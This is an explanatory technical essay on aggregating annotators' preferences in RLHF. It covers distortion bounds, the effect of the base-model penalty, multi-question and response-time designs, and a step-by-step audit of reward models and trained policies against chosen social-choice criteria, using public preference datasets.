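Standard training without a penalty always returns the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues showed that its distortion is at least about η for large η, and at most the square of the maximal lottery's. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, lowered the upper limit to twice the maximal lottery's distortion, so for sharp answers Borda's worst case is now known to be about η. (Below η ≈ 3.8, the older limit is still the tighter one.)

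| η | Maximal lottery (best possible) | Borda, upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 10.00 |

In Alipour and Goyal's analysis, Copeland's rule has the same upper limit on distortion as Borda. Random dictatorship does much worse because its distortion grows in proportion to the number of responses.

The guarantees get weaker as η rises, even though a higher η means more reliable annotators. An annotator who always picks the response she prefers reveals nothing about how strongly she prefers it. If every annotator did this, there would be no finite bound.

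These results also depend on comparing how strongly different people feel. Choices depend only on η multiplied by the utility gap, so a person with sharp judgment and mild feelings answers exactly like a person with poor judgment and strong feelings. Gölz and colleagues remove this ambiguity by assuming that everyone has the same η, so the guarantees may not hold if η differs between people.

### What the base-model penalty changes

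Developers usually keep the policy close to the base model, which can make standard training much worse. Suppose η is 5 and annotators have these utilities for three responses:

| Annotators | D | E | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

If the developer samples H 150 times as often as D or E, nearly all comparisons involving D or E are against H. E beats H 3.6% of the time and D beats H 3.2% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives E a higher reward than D, although annotators prefer D to E 71% to 29% when they compare them directly. This mistake is harmless if the policy can return H. But if the base model almost never produces H, the penalty may limit training to shifting probability between D and E. Strong training then favours E, which has less than a sixth of D's average utility.

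With a family of such examples, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with η. If the developer also samples some pairs much more often than others, the distortion may have no limit. NLHF keeps its bound of about η/2. In its self-play, the opponent must also stay close to the base model, so the comparison between D and E decides the result.

The example depends on the comparison data coming from a very different distribution than the base model's. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the two distributions match. Sampling comparisons from the base model would at least rule out this failure.

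### How much is lost on real ratings

Worst-case populations may be rare. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) treated 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities. For each person in the training data, they simulated one comparison, which the higher-rated coffee always won. They then measured welfare on the ratings of held-out people. The theory gives no finite guarantee when answers are this consistent.

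One study compared the average utility in each of six overlapping groups, such as age groups and coffee experts, with the best that a single lottery could achieve for that group under the same limit on distance from the base policy. For NLHF, the ratio of best achievable to actual utility in the worst-off group averaged 1.28. Choosing coffees uniformly at random did better, with a ratio of 1.12, because training on the whole population had lowered welfare in several groups.

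Brodkey and colleagues' own method brought the ratio down to 1.08. It keeps a lottery for each group, gives each user a weighted mix of the lotteries for her groups, and updates them after every comparison. In theory, it achieves the maximal lottery's bound for every group at once. The guarantee approaches a perfect ratio of 1 for a group whose members share a favourite, because the intensity of their preferences then matters little. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among a chatbot's possible responses. The researchers also chose the groups after looking at some of the ratings. They also treated one person's rating of 5 as equal to another's.

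### Asking each annotator more than one question

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, reach a more hopeful conclusion than Gölz and colleagues. They prove that one comparison per annotator is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. The results don't conflict, because Ge and colleagues assume much more:

- Each annotator's utility is a weighted sum of known features.
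- Every annotator's list of weights has length 1.
- The developer can find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction of the feature space.

Suppose an annotator answers comparisons in random directions, and the developer averages the directions she prefers. By symmetry, this average points in the same direction as her own weights, and its length is the same for every annotator. The developer can therefore learn the population's average weights by pooling one answer from each of many people, and those weights determine the average utility of every response.

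The assumption about length makes it possible to compare people, because it implies that annotators differ in what they care about but not in how much they care overall. Someone who barely distinguishes X from Y must then care about some other feature, and comparisons in other directions reveal which.

One comparison per annotator still can't show how unequally people benefit. Suppose half of a population loves humour, half hates it, and hardly anyone cares about formality. In a second population, formality divides people this way and hardly anyone cares about humour. Every comparison splits evenly in both populations. Average utility doesn't distinguish them either, since a joke and a formal greeting both average zero in each.

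The developer can tell the populations apart by asking each person whether she prefers a response that is much funnier and slightly more formal, and then whether she prefers one that is much funnier and slightly less formal. Nearly everyone in the first population gives the same answer to both questions, while nearly everyone in the second says yes to one and no to the other.

Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per annotator identify the whole distribution of weights, so a developer could also penalise inequality or pick a set of responses that serves different people. One graded question, such as whether the annotator strongly prefers a response, can also identify it if the developer can control how far apart the responses are. Both results assume unlimited data, and estimating the full distribution takes more annotators than estimating the average.

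The two questions need to differ. If p is the probability that a person picks X over Y, asking everyone that same question d times reveals only the population averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d. Under Bradley-Terry, a person's utility gap is log(p/(1 − p))/η, which is not a polynomial in p, so those averages don't generally determine the average gap. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs two populations that give identical answers over d repetitions, although the average of the quantity to be estimated is positive in one and negative in the other.

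Asking people to pick the best of three responses also helps. According to Halpern and colleagues, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that such questions identify people's utilities almost completely under suitable conditions. Each answer gives two comparisons by the same person, because she prefers the response she picks to both of the others. These answers can distinguish populations with the same pairwise shares, such as one split evenly between A > B > C and C > B > A and another split evenly between B > A > C and C > A > B. People in the first population pick A or C, while those in the second pick B or C.

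### Using response times

A developer can also learn about the intensity of people's preferences without asking them more questions. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that response times take almost no extra effort to collect. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses them to estimate the population's average utility gap from one anonymous choice per person.

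They rely on the drift-diffusion model from psychology. An annotator's evidence wanders randomly over time but drifts towards the response she prefers, at a speed v equal to her utility gap. She chooses X when the evidence reaches a threshold b and Y when it reaches −b. Without the times, this is the Bradley-Terry model with η = 2b. With them, strong preferences are visible because they lead to faster decisions. The average decision time is

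(b/v) · tanh(bv).

In the population where 32% prefer X by 1 and 68% prefer Y by 0.2, setting b = 2.5 makes η 5 again. The minority takes 2.5 units of time on average and the majority 5.8. People who pick X therefore take 3.7 units on average, compared with 5.8 for those who pick Y. If everyone were indifferent, both averages would be about 6.3, so response times distinguish this even split from indifference.

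Echenique and colleagues estimate the threshold from the fastest responses, then weight each choice according to its response time. On simulated data and in experiments where people chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, the estimates matched those of a method that was given the threshold. A method that used only the choices remained biased even with more data. Standard datasets for language models don't record response times, so we don't yet know how well the method works on chatbot responses.

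The main difficulty in inferring preference strength from response time is the assumption that everyone has the same threshold for deciding. A careful annotator with strong views may take as long as a hasty one with weak views. Longer texts also take longer to read. *ResponseRank* (2025) therefore compares times only between answers by the same annotator on texts of similar length, and warns that consistently fast annotators may be doing poor work.

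Response times are more trustworthy when compared only within one person's answers. Such comparisons can show that Ann cares more about one question than another, but not that she cares more than Ben does. Arrow's objection therefore applies to response times too, unless the developer assumes that people make decisions in the same way.

### Whether preferences are the right input

Some philosophers and AI researchers think better measurement of preferences doesn't address the main problem. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences leave out much of what people value, including their reasons, and that some values can't be put on a single scale. They add that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. If 40% of annotators take intense pleasure in a response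 that humiliates someone, measuring their pleasure accurately makes a welfare-maximising rule more likely to choose that response.

One proposal is to align AI systems with standards that suit their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and to have the people affected negotiate those standards. A good assistant, like a good accountant, would then warn a user about a fatal flaw in her business plan even if annotators preferred praise.

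Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, also want principles in place of raw preferences, but stress where the principles come from. They think a system's behaviour has to be justifiable to everyone it affects, including people with different values, so the principles should come from a fair process. For the same reason, they think it is not enough for a system to follow its user's intentions or to be helpful, honest and harmless.

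People disagree about principles too. Halpern and colleagues note that a written constitution for an AI system is a product of aggregation, and that someone still has to resolve conflicts between its principles. Three delegates' rankings of three draft standards can form a Condorcet cycle as easily as three annotators' rankings of three responses. Even when people agree on a list of principles, somebody has to decide how to weigh honesty against kindness, which raises the problem of preference intensity again.

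This reply shows that replacing preferences with principles still leaves a need for an aggregation rule, but it doesn't show that annotators' preferences are the right thing to aggregate. Delegates negotiating a standard can ask one another for reasons and reject a preference for humiliating people before anyone counts it, which an annotator picking the better of two responses can't do. For harmful content and professional duties, there is a good case for settling the standards first and using preferences only to choose among responses that meet them. For the style of a poem, a user's preference may be enough justification.

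## Testing a trained system against the chosen criteria

A developer who has settled on standards and an aggregation rule still has to check that training produced what she chose. An audit takes five steps:

1. Write down the criteria before seeing any results, and how large a violation must be to count.
2. Draw prompts from those that users send, and several responses to each.
3. Have several annotators with IDs rank the same responses, and repeat some questions.
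4. Count the violations in the reward model's scores.
5. Count them again in what the trained model writes.

The test criteria must be ones that the chosen aggregation rule satisfies. The Borda count does not satisfy pairwise majority consistency, so a developer who chose it should instead test whether the rewards follow the Borda order.

The audit needs responses from the trained policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy measured on a benchmark's responses can mislead when the policy writes different ones. But a model's ordinary samples may be too alike to reveal disagreement. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested 21 models on everyday prompts. On average, only 15% of sets of four samples contained a response that reflected traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse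 values at once raised this to 60%. Such responses suit checks on unanimity and majorities, but Borda checks should keep the sampling distribution the developer fixed for training, because the Borda order depends on it.

### How many agreeing answers show unanimity

If a share d of the public disagrees, n randomly drawn annotators all agree with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on dissent:

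d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Annotators, all agreeing | Dissent could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 17 | 16% |
| 59 | 5% |

A reward that reverses a 5–0 pair therefore probably contradicts a majority of the public, but the public may not be unanimous. If the public splits 80–20 on each of 100 pairs, a panel of five will be unanimous on about 33 of them.

Collecting 59 labels on each of 1,000 pairs would take 59,000 labels. To reduce this number, the developer can collect five labels per pair, then send only the unanimous pairs that the reward ranks the opposite way to 59 new annotators each. If there are 20 such pairs, the total is 6,180 labels. The first five answers can't count towards the 59, because she selected these pairs for agreement among those answers. She may also want to allow for one accidental answer per pair, which raises the number of new annotators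 from 59 to 93.

### Telling a real cycle from a false one

Suppose the public prefers X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z, each by 55% to 45%, and different annotators judge each pair. Let q be the probability that a sample's majority matches the public's. A false cycle appears if only the result for X and Z is wrong, or if it is right and the other two are wrong. The probability is

q²(1 − q) + q(1 − q)² = q(1 − q).

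With 25 labels per pair, q is about 69% and a false cycle appears 21% of the time. The false-cycle rate falls to 13% with 101 labels and to less than 0.1% with 1,001. If the public splits exactly evenly, the rate is 25% for any odd number of labels.

To confirm a cycle, the developer can test each of its three majorities against an even split and accept the cycle only if all three are significant at the 5% level. She doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because all three have to pass. With 25 labels per pair, each majority needs at least 18 votes, and with 100 it needs at least 59.

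If the same people rank all three responses, a panel of 25 cannot pass. A transitive ranking supports at most two of the cycle's three steps, so 25 people give the cycle at most 50 votes, and the test requires 54. The smallest panel that can pass has 30 people, and it passes only if each step gets exactly 20 votes.

Small panels can still provide evidence when the developer pools many prompts and compares the number of cycles with the number expected by chance. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) develops tests that detect inconsistent comparisons more often than the classical Kendall–Smith test. These tests check whether preference gaps are additive, as Bradley-Terry assumes, so a rejection, like a high agreement cost, doesn't prove that a majority cycle exists.

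Dong and colleagues count a cycle only when all three majorities exceed 50% by a chosen margin. This leaves out cycles too weak to matter, but the developer still needs enough labels to estimate the size of each majority.

### Adding duplicates and reweighting groups

For the duplicate test, the developer paraphrases one response, adds the paraphrase to the data, refits the reward and checks whether the reward gaps between the original responses have changed. She should first check that annotators split about evenly between the paraphrase and the original, since otherwise she has added a better or worse response. She should also refit once on the original data with a new random seed, to see how much the gaps change by chance.

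In the five-annotator profile, the Bradley-Terry fit puts B ahead of A by 0.31. Adding an exact copy of C raises that lead to 0.76, although no annotator's view of A or B has changed. If the developer had set a limit of 0.10 on this change, the standard fit would fail, and she could try the weighted loss.

In the subgroup test, the evaluator doubles one group's weight, refits the reward model and records which responses change rank. The evaluator should also compare the model's predictions with each group's answers separately. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical case with two equally large groups, in which 80% of the first and 20% of the second prefer option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second matches the overall figure of 50% exactly but reverses the two groups' preferences.

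Estimates are less certain for smaller groups. Near an even split, a sample of 25 people from a group gives a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and a sample of 400 gives about 5. Reweighting can change how a trained model behaves. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) found that models trained on different groups' ratings behaved differently.

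### What public datasets can support

With one label per pair, a 100–0 preference looks the same as a 60–40 one, so the developer can't tell which pairs are unanimous or which response a majority prefers. Three labels that form a cycle may reflect only who happened to answer. Pooling labels from similar prompts recovers average shares, but only if the public splits the same way on each prompt. She can still run the duplicate test, because it compares two fits to the same labels. She can also add pairs whose answer is predictable, such as a correct calculation and a copy with an error.

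Comparisons often have only one label. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed vote shares, so it used only the small part of one dataset that had at least two labels per comparison.

Zhang and colleagues compared their dataset, Community Alignment, with two older ones: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH) and PRISM, a 2024 collection of conversations on topics such as values. In both older datasets, only one person judged each prompt. PRISM records who that person was, so a developer can reweight groups. *PLURAL* (2026) reports that PRISM leans heavily towards Western countries and is too small to train country-specific models.

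Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts for which at least 10 annotators each picked the best of four responses. If all ten annotators of a prompt pick response W, they all prefer W to the other three. But if four pick W, three X, two Y and one Z, only the seven who picked W or X have revealed which of those two they prefer. The data can therefore identify unanimous favourites but not, in general, majority rankings.

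Two other collections contain full rankings: the Habermas Machine data, which Nasipuri and colleagues used, and data from an OpenAI study described in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). In the OpenAI study, about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four responses to each prompt they saw. After cleaning, 986 prompts remained, with about 17 participants each.

HelpSteer2 has scores from five annotators. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, its first release gave only their mean, so users couldn't tell five middling scores from a mixture of high and low ones. A later release added the individual scores.

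| Dataset | People and labels | Checks it can support |
|---|---|---|
| HH | 115 people, 169,352 comparisons, one person per prompt | Duplicates |
| PRISM | 1,500 people, 27,172 comparisons, one person per prompt | Duplicates, large subgroups |
| HelpSteer2 | Five scores, now published individually | Weak evidence of unanimity |
| Habermas Machine | 2,710 questions, five rankings each | Weak evidence of unanimity, each panel's majority ranking |
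| Community Alignment | 3,603 people, 233,319 comparisons, 2,582 prompts with at least 10 people | Unanimous favourites, subgroups |
| CoVal | About 1,000 people, 986 prompts, about 17 people each | Unanimity to within about 16%, majority rankings, large subgroups |

A typical CoVal prompt has too few participants to confirm a cycle, since that takes at least 30 transitive rankings.

In *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues (2026) published 44,226 choices by 8,167 players of interactive stories. The data include every option a player saw, which helps in working out how sampling affected a Borda score. But the choices show what keeps players engaged in a story, which may differ from what they would endorse in a chatbot's advice.

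### Why held-out accuracy hides violations

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held out from training. Accuracy combines all the errors into one number, so it doesn't show which preferences the model reversed.

Suppose a test set has 100 pairs with ten labels each. Annotators are unanimous on 20 pairs and split 60–40 on the other 80. A model that always picks the majority label matches 68% of the labels. Reversing four unanimous pairs lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points, and so does reversing twenty of the 60–40 pairs. Two models can therefore both score 64%, although one violates a fifth of the unanimous preferences and the other violates none. The developer has to report results on unanimous pairs separately, as Nasipuri and colleagues did.

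Low accuracy in predicting individual choices may reflect disagreement between annotators more than a bad fit. Hitzig and colleagues used the CoVal participants' criteria for a good response to score new responses. The scores predicted individual choices a little over 60% of the time but matched the crowd's order on about 75% of pairs. They computed the crowd's order by averaging each response's position in people's rankings, which is the Borda count. A developer who chose majority rule would have to compare the scores with the majority's order instead.

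### From the reward to the policy

A policy may fail the criteria even if its reward model passes, and the evidence on how well reward-model tests predict policy behaviour is mixed. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its accuracy scores strongly predicted performance in best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward. For reinforcement learning, a good score was necessary but not sufficient for good performance, because the result also depended on the training setup. The paper advises developers to reuse the top-scoring reward model's training recipe in their own setup instead of just taking the model.

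That difference makes sense because best-of-N only has to pick the best of the responses the model already generates, while reinforcement learning moves the model towards new ones. How far it moves depends partly on the size of the reward gaps and the base model's tendencies.

One way to test the policy is to treat it as another annotator. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) has a language model choose between two responses and compares its choices with people's. This test is easy to run, but it measures how the model judges responses, not which responses it writes. A model could choose B over C when asked and still write C most of the time if its base model strongly favoured C.

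The developer also has to sample what the model writes. If C never appears in 100 outputs, its probability is below 3% with 95% confidence, by the formula for unanimity. Because most outputs will match no response in the original data, annotators should also compare pairs of new outputs to the same prompt. If everyone prefers one output to the other, the policy violates ex post efficiency. Almost any language model will fail this strict test, because it will occasionally write something clumsy. The developer should therefore decide in advance how often an inferior response may appear.

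An evaluator can also test whether training moved the model in the right direction. For each pair of responses where every annotator preferred the same one, she can divide each response's probability under the trained model by its probability under the base model. The preferred response should have the larger ratio. If it does, but the trained model is still more likely to write the other response, training moved the model in the right direction but not far enough.

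### A filled-in audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer who chose majority rule has 60 annotators rank four responses to each of 300 prompts. She then draws 50 outputs per prompt from the policy, and annotators match each output to the closest of the four responses.

| Check | Limit set in advance | Reward | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous preferences (84 pairs) | Reward: no reversals. Policy: worse response in at most 5% of outputs | 1 reversed: fail | 9%: fail |
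| Condorcet winner first or most frequent (281 prompts) | At least 90% of prompts | 267 prompts, 95%: pass | 233 prompts, 83%: fail |
| Paraphrase added (50 prompts) | No reward gap moves by more than 0.10 | Largest change 0.27: fail | Not run |
| One group's weight doubled (300 prompts) | First place changes on at most 10% of prompts | 8%: pass | Not run |

She also finds four confirmed cycles among the 1,200 sets of three responses. The cycles are in the annotators' preferences, so she reports them without a pass or fail. She leaves two policy checks blank because each would require retraining the policy.

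On at least 34 prompts, the reward model ranks the Condorcet winner first but the policy returns something else more often. A different aggregation rule wouldn't fix those failures, so she should look at the base model and the strength of the training first. For the paraphrase failure, she could try the weighted loss. After changing the system in response to these results, she needs new prompts for the next audit, because the old ones would mainly test whether she had fixed the failures she already knew about.
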